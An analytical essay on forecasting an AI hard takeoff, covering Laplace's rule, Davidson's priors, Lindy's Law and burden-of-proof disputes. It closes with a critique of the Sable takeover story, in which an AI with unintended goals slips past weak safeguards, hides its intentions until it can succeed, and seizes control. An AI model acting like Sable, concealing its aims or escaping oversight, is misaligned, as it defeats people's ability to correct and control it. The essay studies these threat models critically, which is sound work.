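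Alasdair MacIntyre gave the idea its best-known illustration in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that his prediction has failed, because he has just invented the wheel and nobody else can now do so. MacIntyre limited his conclusion to discoveries that consist in "the elaboration of a radically new concept" (quoted in *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?*), so it doesn't cover a longer bridge or a faster chip.

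These arguments rule out forecasting the full content of a new idea, but not forecasting that somebody will make a discovery with a given effect. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* correctly points out that a person predicting the general theory of relativity in 1901 would already need to know Einstein's equations. But astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Without knowing the equations, a physicist in 1901 could sensibly have predicted that someone would explain the drift within twenty years, and would have been right. Szilard made the same type of forecast about his unknown element.

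People can forecast how many inventions will come without knowing what any of them will be. A patent office, for example, can plan next year's staffing from the number of past applications.

McDonough notes that Popper immediately made an exception for conditional predictions, such as those economists make about what will follow under certain conditions. The claim that AI progress will accelerate if the returns to research stay above 1 is conditional in this way. The claim that AI will advance rapidly from human level to superintelligence some time in the 2030s is unconditional, and looks much more like the prophecies Popper was attacking.

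Step 3 also overlooks that unknown knowledge upsets a forecast only if it would change the outcome. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation and could not foresee later advances in farming and birth control. The example supports Popper, but it also makes his argument harder to use against a hard takeoff. Malthus's forecast failed because people discovered ways around a limit he thought would hold, and a forecast that AI will stall can fail for the same reason.

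The formal version of Popper's argument applies to a predictor's own results. A mathematics teacher can often predict what a class will discover next week, because the teacher already knows it. People who forecast a takeoff lack this advantage, since the later discoveries would come from systems more capable than they are. The content of those discoveries is therefore even harder to guess, which fits Rescher's view in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012) that much future knowledge is inscrutable today. But this difficulty has no direct bearing on whether the discoveries will happen.

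### Existence proofs and expert judgment

A forecaster who can't describe a discovery needs some other reason to expect it. An existence proof shows that the discovery is possible, but this may change the forecast only slightly. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. His central estimate of the chance that someone would develop AGI by 2036 was about 8 percent, assuming a 10 percent chance that it is impossible. If he took the human brain as proof that AGI is possible, his estimate would rise only to about 9 percent, because nearly all of his doubt was about when it would be developed.

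Experts can estimate when a discovery will come. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, and adds, in effect, that nobody really knows. He can't describe the principle he expects researchers to find, but he has read the competing theories of the cortex and may have a feel for how fast the field is moving. His guess is evidence, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but nobody has predicted a long series of AI paradigms and had the predictions scored. A researcher's feel for the subject may therefore be accurate or worthless, and we can't tell which from how confident the researcher is.

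### Laplace's rule and the choice of unit

A base rate seems more objective, since it needs only a count of past successes and failures. When there have been no successes, forecasters sometimes use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the proportion of successes.

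Count each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date of AI research, as a failed attempt to build AGI. After seventy failures, the chance of failing again next year is 71/72. The chance of failing ten years in a row is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

or about 88 percent, which leaves about 12 percent for success within the decade. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m/(n + m + 1). With 64 failures and sixteen years to go, Davidson got 20 percent for AGI by 2036.

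A forecast should count attempts to build AI in researcher-years rather than calendar years, because far more researchers work on it now than in 1956. Suppose the next decade will contain three times as much research as the whole period since 1956. If each researcher-year is one attempt and all N attempts so far have failed, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next decade at 3N/(4N + 1), which is about 75 percent for any large N.

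Both calculations use the same record and the same rule. The result also depends on whether the forecast gives equal weight to equal amounts of effort or to equal percentage increases in effort. If total effort quadruples in ten years, it doubles twice. At that rate, it would have doubled fourteen times since 1956.

| What counts as one attempt | Failures so far | Attempts in the next decade | Chance of success |
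|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A doubling of total effort | 14 | 2 | 12% |
| A year of work by one researcher | N | 3N | 75% |

Using months instead of years hardly changes the forecast at this stage, which is still about 12 percent for the next decade. The forecast depends more on whether the thousandth researcher adds as much to the chance of success as the tenth did. Davidson prefers to measure added effort in percentage increases, partly because he thinks the effort needed is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If someone has no idea whether a problem will take a thousand or a million researcher-years, going from 1,000 to 2,000 should seem about as promising as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

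The record gives some support to counting calendar years rather than researcher-years. At the same steady growth rate, counting researcher-years would also have given about a 75 percent chance of success for each of the decades that began in 1996, 2006 and 2016. By that method, the chance of three failed decades in a row was only about 1 in 64, compared with 58 percent when counting calendar years. A forecaster who began in 1996 with equal confidence in the two methods should therefore now strongly favour calendar years. The 75 percent figure is useful mainly as a warning that a reasonable-looking unit can produce a misleading forecast.

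Laplace's rule has a worse problem, which changing the unit can't fix. It assumes a 50 percent chance that the first attempt will succeed. Applied to AI, it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is too high for any ambitious research project.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt. If that chance is 1/N, and the forecaster otherwise updates as Laplace did, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m/(N + n + m − 1). Davidson favoured a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based this range on comparisons between AGI and other ambitious goals, including eleven scientific and technological projects with a median completion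 time of 75 years, and called all his arguments for it fairly weak.

After seventy years of failure, these values give chances of about 0.9, 5.6 and 2.6 percent respectively for the next decade. The highest is about six times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from what the forecaster believed before AI research began. Once Davidson had fixed the starting value, the choice of unit mattered less. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted growth in research effort and 15 percent when he counted growth in compute.

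The formula also shows that people learn little from a long wait. If the yearly chance of success starts at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth. The fact that people have been promising AGI since the 1950s is therefore a poor reason to think it is centuries away. Anyone who puts the chance very low today must start from the assumption that, as of 1956, the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years.

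A commenter quoted in *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the framework useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of building AGI would be. Davidson replies that the trials need not be real. They are used to produce a spread of probabilities over the total effort required, and other reasonable methods give similar results. This seems right, but it means that the forecaster's judgment determines the answer. The framework also excludes, by design, any evidence about how close AI already is to AGI. That made it a sensible starting point in 2021, but by late 2026, after the mathematical results and METR's measurements, the excluded evidence matters far more than the formula.

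Even a good estimate for AGI would not be an estimate for a hard takeoff, because the forecaster would have to count only discoveries that lead to superintelligence within months. Nobody knows what the track record for such discoveries looks like. One could list six landmarks on the way to today's chatbots, from the first neural networks to models that reason at length before answering. None of them caused a hard takeoff, so Laplace's rule gives the next landmark a 1 in 8 chance of causing one, though this number comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption of even odds. The AI Impacts study does count real successes, but these are jumps in past technologies rather than hard takeoffs.

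### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a much better AI paradigm could exist, in answer to people who say someone would already have found it. He compares the search for one to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. A proof would bring a million dollars and lasting fame, yet mathematicians have failed to find one in more than a century and a half. The proof need not be enormously complicated, since many proofs that look elegant afterwards took great effort to find. Byrnes suggests that a simple core of intelligence could be hidden in the same way.

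In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that others have independently verified the proof and suggests that it may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

The proof helps Byrnes's case. It shows that a field full of talented people with strong incentives can take 167 years to find an important idea. He also chose the example before anyone knew how it would turn out, so it avoids the hindsight that affects the story of Szilard. And it shows that people can reasonably forecast a discovery without knowing its details. In 2025 anyone could have predicted that someone would prove the hypothesis, and many mathematicians presumably expected it, without knowing any of the proof.

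Forecasting from the number of years without a proof worked badly here. In November 2025, after 166 years of failure, Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 168 chance (0.6 percent) of a proof in the following year. One unlikely event doesn't refute the rule, but the rule treated 2026 like any other year, even though mathematicians had acquired a new way of searching for proofs. A forecast based on effort, including the effort of machines, would have predicted an earlier proof.

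Drawing conclusions about an unnamed discovery in AI is much harder than drawing them about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann stated exactly what mathematicians needed to prove, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof, but nobody has stated the missing principle of intelligence or knows whether there is one. A researcher could have the right idea and fail to recognise it because the first test on a toy problem looked unimpressive. The comparison with a simple core also requires the proof to be simple, and finding a proof doesn't show that it is.

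The two discoveries would also differ in their effects, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not make any machine smarter, while the takeoff argument requires the missing idea to raise AI from modest ability to superintelligence almost at once. We cannot prove by theorem whether an idea about learning would do that. Byrnes concedes that it is rather rare for a valuable technology to advance suddenly through an idea people could have found years earlier. His examples, which include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat, show that people do overlook simple ideas for a long time, though neither of these ideas changed very much.

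Claude's part in the proof also complicates Byrnes's position, because it suggests that language models could be much more than the research aids he expected. He anticipated this objection and answered that he doesn't much mind who finds the new paradigm, because his worries concern what happens afterwards. That is a fair answer about the danger. But if language models find the paradigm, powerful AI will already be widespread when it arrives, and the jump in capability to the new systems will be smaller.

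### Obstacles that nobody describes

Sceptics also make forecasts without content. A common one is that language models will never reach superintelligence because it requires a new paradigm. Another is that AI will stay limited until it has continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release.

On the scale used above, continual learning is a grade 2 obstacle, while "a new paradigm" with no further description is grade 4. To expect a long delay, a sceptic must not only name the obstacle but also think that researchers will take a long time to overcome it, which is a forecast about a discovery nobody has made. A sceptic who says that no one knows how to build continual learning has explained why AI lacks it today, but hasn't shown that AI will still lack it in 2030. Patel gave up his own version of the sceptic's argument in 2026.

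Scott Alexander takes this up in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He is willing to suppose that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long a new paradigm would take. For an answer he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something of unknown duration will, on average, last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last breakthrough came t years ago, the chance of the next one within x years is

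x/(t + x).

This is nearly the same as Laplace's formula, except that it counts time from the last success. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so Alexander gives an equally big advance a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so an advance of that size gets a 25 percent chance within about five. He thinks the wait could be shorter, because the number of researchers is growing unusually fast and he expects a further boost once AI can contribute. He also expects the next discovery to be put to use sooner than the transformer, which came five years before ChatGPT. Most of that time went into building bigger systems, and the big data centres now exist.

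This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that needing a new paradigm puts AGI beyond their lifetime, since a 25 percent chance within five years is high enough to worry about. But the argument works only if the next advance as big as the transformer would be enough for AGI. AI has had several advances of that size, and each left the field short of AGI. If the missing discovery is of a kind that has never happened in AI, we should count from 1956, and the same formula gives 4 percent within three years and 7 percent within five. Alexander's forecast that something important will happen is plausible, but a sceptic can accept it and still doubt that it will be the discovery AGI requires.

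He also argues that laboratories have little reason to look hard for a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then progress at the old rate. This forecast also relies on an unspecified breakthrough, because it assumes that at least one of the proposals works and that researchers can tell which one within months.

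His companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), gives a counterexample. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each taking over when the last reached its limit. It then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody was willing to pay for the next generation. Plenty of people are willing to pay for AI, so the comparison may not hold. But money can't guarantee that a new method will be ready when the old one fails.

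The dispute is also hard to settle while people disagree about what counts as a new paradigm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of relying on scale, raised this problem in an earlier exchange with Alexander. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he complained that a "deep learning based model" could mean a pure neural network or a hybrid in which deep learning is only one part. If such a hybrid reached AGI, both sides could say they had been right. Marcus made a clearer forecast when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no AGI by 2029. The bet doesn't explain what would cause the delay, but it has a date and can be proved wrong. Naam's claim that the self-improvement loop is five to ten times too weak is better still, because people can check it before the outcome is known.

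Arguments about AI often leave out steps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions they found, 76 percent depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated 95 percent of their forecasts aloud but left about a third of their claims about cause and effect unspoken. On any given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises. Disagreements about existential risk came mostly from forecasts and claims about cause and effect, and rarely from current facts.

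An unspoken premise is different from an unspecified breakthrough. Many unspoken premises are too obvious to mention. One example is that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. The language models also had to infer what the speakers had left out, assuming each speaker was coherent. So the 76 percent figure is weak evidence of how many of these arguments are bad, but it does make it implausible that only believers in a takeoff skip steps.

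Koçak and colleagues reconstruct an optimistic argument that also relies on unspecified discoveries. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are manageable, partly because countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. He described one such countermeasure, a personal AI assistant that would block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. But for dangers that nobody has met yet, the argument depends on defences that nobody has invented. Critics who reject the assumption that someone will find the last piece of the puzzle should be just as suspicious of LeCun's assumption about future defences.

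### Who has to prove what

Each side tends to think the other bears the burden of proof. Williams sympathises with what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving fast but doubts that superintelligence will soon transform the world. One of his reasons is that crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. On this view, believers in a takeoff have to make the case, and until they do, one should expect a more ordinary future.

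In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander grants that every exponential trend flattens eventually, but forecasters have often predicted the flattening too early, as they did year after year in official projections of solar power. He argues that anyone who says AI will never reach a dangerous level should therefore offer a model of what will stop it, or else fall back on Lindy's Law, which estimates how much longer a trend will last from how long it has lasted so far. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, the law gives only a 22 percent chance that the trend will end within the next two years.

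Both appeal to a base rate, and both have to choose what to count. Nearly all predictions that the world is about to be transformed have failed, but AI has kept improving in nearly every year. Both counts are valid, though they measure different things.

Alexander's rule also offers less support for a hard takeoff than it seems to. It estimates the time until a trend changes shape, and a sudden acceleration is as much a change of shape as a slowdown. Someone who forecasts an upward bend therefore needs a model of what will cause it, just as someone who forecasts a plateau does. A believer in a hard takeoff can argue that no bend is necessary because the existing trend is already steep enough, but the estimate then depends on when that trend began. As Williams notes, the length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every seven months from 2019, and has been doubling every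 three to four months since 2024. If that speed-up counts as a change of shape, the present trend is only two years old, and the chance that it changes again within two years is 50 percent instead of 22 percent.

Assigning the burden of proof claim by claim is more useful. Showing that a hard takeoff is possible takes very little, since no known law of nature or economics forbids it, and anyone who says it is impossible has a heavy burden of proof. Showing that it is likely takes much more. A proponent has to give some reason to expect the missing discovery within a stated time, and a separate reason to think it would have the required effect. Existence proofs and base rates can help with the first but add almost nothing to the second.

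Saying there will be no hard takeoff is an equally strong claim in the other direction, because a sceptic has to explain what will hold AI back and why researchers won't get round it in time. Williams concedes that none of the reasons he knows for doubting imminent superintelligence is conclusive. He also thinks the best of them concern speed and scale rather than the general direction of AI progress. That concession does little to support a hard takeoff, which is a claim about speed. The people Williams calls directionally correct could be right about where AI is going but wrong by ten years about how long the last stage takes.

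People on both sides often defend a modest claim and then reason from a stronger one. A believer may argue that nobody can rule out a takeoff next year and then plan as if it were coming. A sceptic may argue that nobody has shown a takeoff to be likely. The sceptic can defend that claim by answering the existing arguments, without explaining what would prevent a takeoff, but the claim doesn't justify saying that the probability is low.

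## What a takeoff scenario can show as a thought experiment

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so people who argue about one have to imagine it. Some imagined cases are a few lines long, like Good's machine that designs a better machine, while others fill several chapters. Such a scenario can be useful without being a forecast, but its use depends on what thought experiments can show.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, thinks a thought experiment is simply an argument in narrative form. It assumes an imagined situation and adds vivid details that the conclusion doesn't need. Galileo's falling stones are a standard example. Suppose heavier stones fall faster, as Aristotle's followers believed, and a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone,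 so it should fall faster. The assumption leads to a contradiction, and the same argument works for any heavy objects. Norton thinks every thought experiment can be rewritten as a plain argument and is only as good as that argument. Some philosophers think the best thought experiments give a more direct insight into the laws of nature, but it would be hard to claim that for stories about superintelligence.

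Daniel Dennett called thought experiments "intuition pumps", a term he coined in 1980 for John Searle's Chinese Room. In that story, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Most readers feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Dennett thought this was because the story distracted them from how enormously complicated the rule book would have to be. He valued good intuition pumps and invented many himself. He advised people to "turn the knobs", changing one detail at a time to see whether the intuition survives.

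### Nordmann's "if and then"

A sound thought experiment can still mislead people about what to do. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) found that writers in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement tend to begin by supposing that some remote technology might exist and end by demanding action on its consequences. They stop treating the technology as hypothetical, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

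Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Nordmann accepts this conditional, but he objects when people shorten it to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. He contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water if global warming continues, where people still debate the condition itself, including whether the warming will continue and how to stop it.

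Nordmann also distinguishes physical possibility, which covers everything the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, which covers what people can build. An existence proof or a coherent story usually establishes only physical possibility.

Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on futures that aren't credible. This is a reasonable complaint about bare possibilities, but judgments of what is credible can go out of date. One of his examples in 2007 was the proposal to change criminal law so that machines could be held responsible as they gained more agency. Companies now use AI agents, so it has become a practical question who should answer for the agents' actions. In reply to critics like Nordmann, the philosopher Armin Grunwald argued that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as people make clear what kind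 of knowledge it rests on. Grunwald would call such speculation exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

Takeoff scenarios have at least four uses, and each calls for something different from the story.

| Use | What the story needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| To show possibility | Steps consistent with everything we know | Readers take "nothing forbids it" to mean "someone could build it" |
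| To reveal a hidden assumption | Enough detail to see what each step depends on | Readers check only the details that are easy to change |
| To estimate probability | A comparison with all the other ways events could go | Readers judge by how convincing the story is |
| To rehearse a response | Decisions that real people might face | The author has already decided how everyone responds |

### The advances that Sable needs

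Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell the story of Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company called Galvanic, which eventually takes over the world. *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, says plainly that the story isn't a prediction. But the story does assume some specific technical advances. The video channel AI in Context quotes them in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on its own retelling:

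- Sable has a long-term memory more like a person's, so it can learn things and remember them.
- It performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. The story has it thinking on 200,000 chips at once, like 200,000 brains that share their memories.
- It does most of its reasoning in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers, instead of in words.

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate how much thinking this allows. At a hundred vectors a second on each chip, sixteen hours of work produces more than a trillion vectors. If each vector counted as one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to think as much.

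Nearly all of the fourteen thousand years comes from running 200,000 chips in parallel. In sixteen hours a single chip produces 5.76 million vectors, which by the same measure is thirty days of human thought. Without the second advance, Galvanic would have 200,000 workers who had each thought about a problem for a month. They could do a great deal, but many problems can't be divided into 200,000 pieces, so the fourteen thousand years are useful thinking time only if the chips work as one mind.

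All three are at grade 2 or better on the scale of specificity above, since one can say what each must do and researchers have worked on all of them. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a method of running several streams of computation through one model and combining the results. The benefit was like that of a larger model, but grew only with the logarithm of the number of streams. If that relation held all the way up, 200,000 streams would give about six times the benefit of eight. This doesn't refute the story, because Sable's shared memory is a different method. But it shows that adding machines can bring only a very modest improvement, while the story needs an unusually strong one.

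### What the retelling leaves out

AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that promotes work on AI safety, presents it under the title *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The retelling is a good example of varying a thought experiment's details, as Dennett recommends. It leaves out the long-term memory, has Sable reason in ordinary text, and replaces the single mind with many separate copies. The notes say most of the changes were made for simplicity and similarity to current AI. They add that a risky situation may not require major design breakthroughs, since more capable versions of today's technology "might be sufficient".

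The retelling still ends in catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the three advances don't matter, because an author can choose any ending. It shows only that someone could write a coherent version without them. Besides removing these advances, the retelling gives its AI an ability to retrain itself directly, which the book's Sable doesn't use.

Following Norton's approach, we can list what both versions keep and ask whether it supports the ending. Both have an AI far more capable than anything before it, with goals its makers didn't intend and inadequate safeguards. If these premises are true, disaster is at least a serious possibility, and it hardly matters whether the AI thinks in words or vectors. So the retelling supports a conditional claim about what very capable AI might do. Removing the specific breakthroughs makes the scenario more general, but it also removes the explanation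 of why the AI became so capable. The book's version attributed this to the parallel running, while the retelling refers only to "more capable versions" of existing systems.

The book's story also assumes that the rest of the world stays much the same as AI advances, which is easy to miss because the story never has to state it. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, complains that the world around Sable has barely changed, even though Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training. Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the system without question, and there are no meaningful AI regulations. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world where AI has reached Sable's level. He points out that job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could easily come before superintelligence,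 and that public alarm about them could push governments to act.

### Collier's objection and the reply about speed

In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier says she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's whole book rests on the assumption of a fast takeoff, which by her count gets two sentences in the introduction. She objects that they spend whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want and very little on how it would come to exist. The book says that humanity will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Collier argues that this makes sense only if today's AI is too different from superintelligence to teach us much, and that without "some radical discontinuity" the claim that disaster is certain is very hard to believe.

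Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their argument needs a fast takeoff. Their supplement *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* says it is enough for AI to keep getting better, at whatever speed, at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. The plot fits this claim. As Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, points out, Sable considers an intelligence explosion but decides it can't start one yet, because it doesn't know how to make a more advanced version share its goals. It becomes superintelligent only after people have lost control. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow version of the plausible scenarios. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

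Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, gave the most detailed defence in a LessWrong rebuttal. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. What we already know about spacecraft is relevant to deflecting it, but we get only one attempt because failure would kill everyone. So we can have a single try even if the final problem resembles earlier ones.

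Replying in the comments, Collier agrees that her review was wrong to tie the argument to an intelligence explosion in the classic sense, but she still holds that the story needs a large break between the dangerous AI and everything before it. Sable gains new abilities overnight, and its makers' earlier safety work stops being useful. Another commenter replies that this is not unusual, since one generation of real models can bring about three big technical advances at once. That commenter puts the story at roughly the 80th percentile of strangeness, given current trends.

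The two sides are partly talking about different properties. Speed and discontinuity can occur separately, so the statement "our argument doesn't depend on speed" is true but doesn't answer Collier's revised objection. Harms partly answers it by pointing out that if we get only one try, smooth progress doesn't give us another. But a single try is much less frightening when it closely resembles many earlier successes. Engineers get only one chance to open a new bridge to traffic, and they usually succeed because the bridge is much like others they have built. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why methods that worked on the last AI too weak to take over would fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Kraus likewise says the book doesn't explain why there would be such a sharp break.

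AIs could come to have a reason to attempt a takeover without a jump in capability. An AI that could not succeed has little reason to try, so its good behaviour may not show much about what it would do once it could. A smooth increase in ability would then bring a sudden change in behaviour. This is plausible, and Harms suggests something similar, though he calls it a hard question whether the first dangerous AI will be much like current models. It is a good argument for serious risk, which Collier accepts, but it does not establish the near-certainty in the book's title.

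There may also never be a moment that counts as the one try. Another participant in the discussion expects many AI systems to take on more control over many years, with people correcting faults in each generation. The participant compared this to genetically enhanced humans, who might gradually come to run companies and governments without a first "superhuman" ever seizing power. Others replied that gradual change might only make it harder to notice when the last chance to turn back had passed. The dispute is now about how control changes hands rather than how fast capability grows, and the Sable story can't settle it because it has only one AI at Sable's level.

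### Why detailed stories seem likely

People find it hard to read a vivid scenario without judging how likely it is, and their judgment tends to be wrong in a predictable way. The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance that one of them happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people break this rule. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, to 142 students. When asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85 percent of the students chose the second.

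Their studies of forecasting are closer to takeoff scenarios. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half the students gave a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people an average chance of 2.2 percent. The other half gave an earthquake in California that caused such a flood an average chance of 3.1 percent, although the first description includes every case covered by the second.

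Experts made the same mistake. That July, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 percent.

A causal link seems to be important to the effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58 percent chose the second. Only 29 percent made the same error when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men. Age helps explain a heart attack, and an explanation makes an event feel more likely.

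*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Jason Collins, reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found some support for this themselves. In another version of the heart-attack question, 65 percent of students erred when asked for percentages, but only 25 percent when asked how many men out of 100. A reader of the Sable story could try this by imagining a hundred possible futures and counting those in which an AI gains all three advances. This can prevent inconsistent answers, but it doesn't make them accurate, because the futures are imaginary.

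Yudkowsky has warned of this problem himself in his LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy*, which retells the Istanbul study and advises readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. By that standard, his own story about Sable is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, as the supplement acknowledges.

The same rule complicates the complaint about unspecified breakthroughs. "Some discovery will cause a hard takeoff" is at least as probable as "parallel scaling will cause a hard takeoff", because the first claim includes the second. A critic who demands a mechanism is asking for a claim that is less probable but will feel more convincing. The demand is still reasonable, because people can look for evidence about a named mechanism. But naming one should raise a reader's estimate only if there is evidence for it.

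### Causes that are missing from the list

The Istanbul result may reflect a failure of imagination as much as a failure of logic. The analysts who estimated the diplomatic break on its own may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. In that case, their 0.14 percent was too low, and the other group's figure may have been closer to the truth.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this kind of failure in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for "all other problems". They asked people to divide 100 failures among the branches. Some saw the full tree, while others saw versions with three main branches removed.

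People given a shortened tree should have moved all the missing cases into "all other problems". Judging by the answers to the full tree, one group should have put about 47 cases there but put only 14. Another group, with different branches missing, should have put 61 there but put only 23. Professional mechanics did better but still moved only about half of what they should have. Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under "other", or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

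This error has the opposite effect to the conjunction fallacy. Someone who reads only the Sable story may overestimate the probability of that path and underestimate the probability of all the paths nobody has written down, so their estimate of the total could be too high or too low. Sceptics are equally prone to this error. Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow AI down, and a reader who finds an answer to all seven may conclude too quickly that nothing else could slow it down.

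### Steps, routes and the multiple-stage fallacy

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on whether one thinks of a takeoff as a series of steps or a set of alternative routes. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, each with a 70 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

Now suppose there are ten independent routes to a takeoff, each with only a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one works is

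1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

Sceptics tend to calculate the probability that every step in a scenario happens, which can be low even when each step is likely. Believers tend to add up many unlikely routes to takeoff, which together can have close to even odds.

Yudkowsky calls one misuse of the first the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made his chance of getting through all six about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

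Yudkowsky thinks arguments that multiply probabilities across many stages usually combine several mistakes. People forget that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the estimated chance of surviving the fifth should go up. People are also reluctant to give anything a 95 percent probability, and many cautious estimates multiply into a tiny number. They also leave out ways of reaching the end that skip some stages.

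The correction can be large. If the first of the five steps has a 70 percent chance and each success raises the chance of the next to 90 percent, the total is 46 percent instead of 17 percent. Something like this may apply to AI. For example, if systems turn out to be excellent at choosing experiments, high returns to research also become more likely.

But calling an argument a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show that its answer is too low. The stages may be real, and the probabilities may already be conditional. Success at one stage can also make the next one harder, as when an early burst of AI progress frightens governments into restricting it. Silver's forecast is also a selected example, because people tend to forget the many candidates who were given low odds by such a calculation and lost. Someone who makes fifty separate forecasts of 2 percent should expect about one of the events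 to happen.

The calculation for alternative routes has a matching weakness, since it assumes the routes are independent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on the same condition, such as the returns to research staying high, which has a 10 percent chance of holding. If it holds, each route has a 50 percent chance of working, and if it doesn't, none works. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now about 10 percent instead of 40 percent, and adding a hundred more routes would hardly change it.

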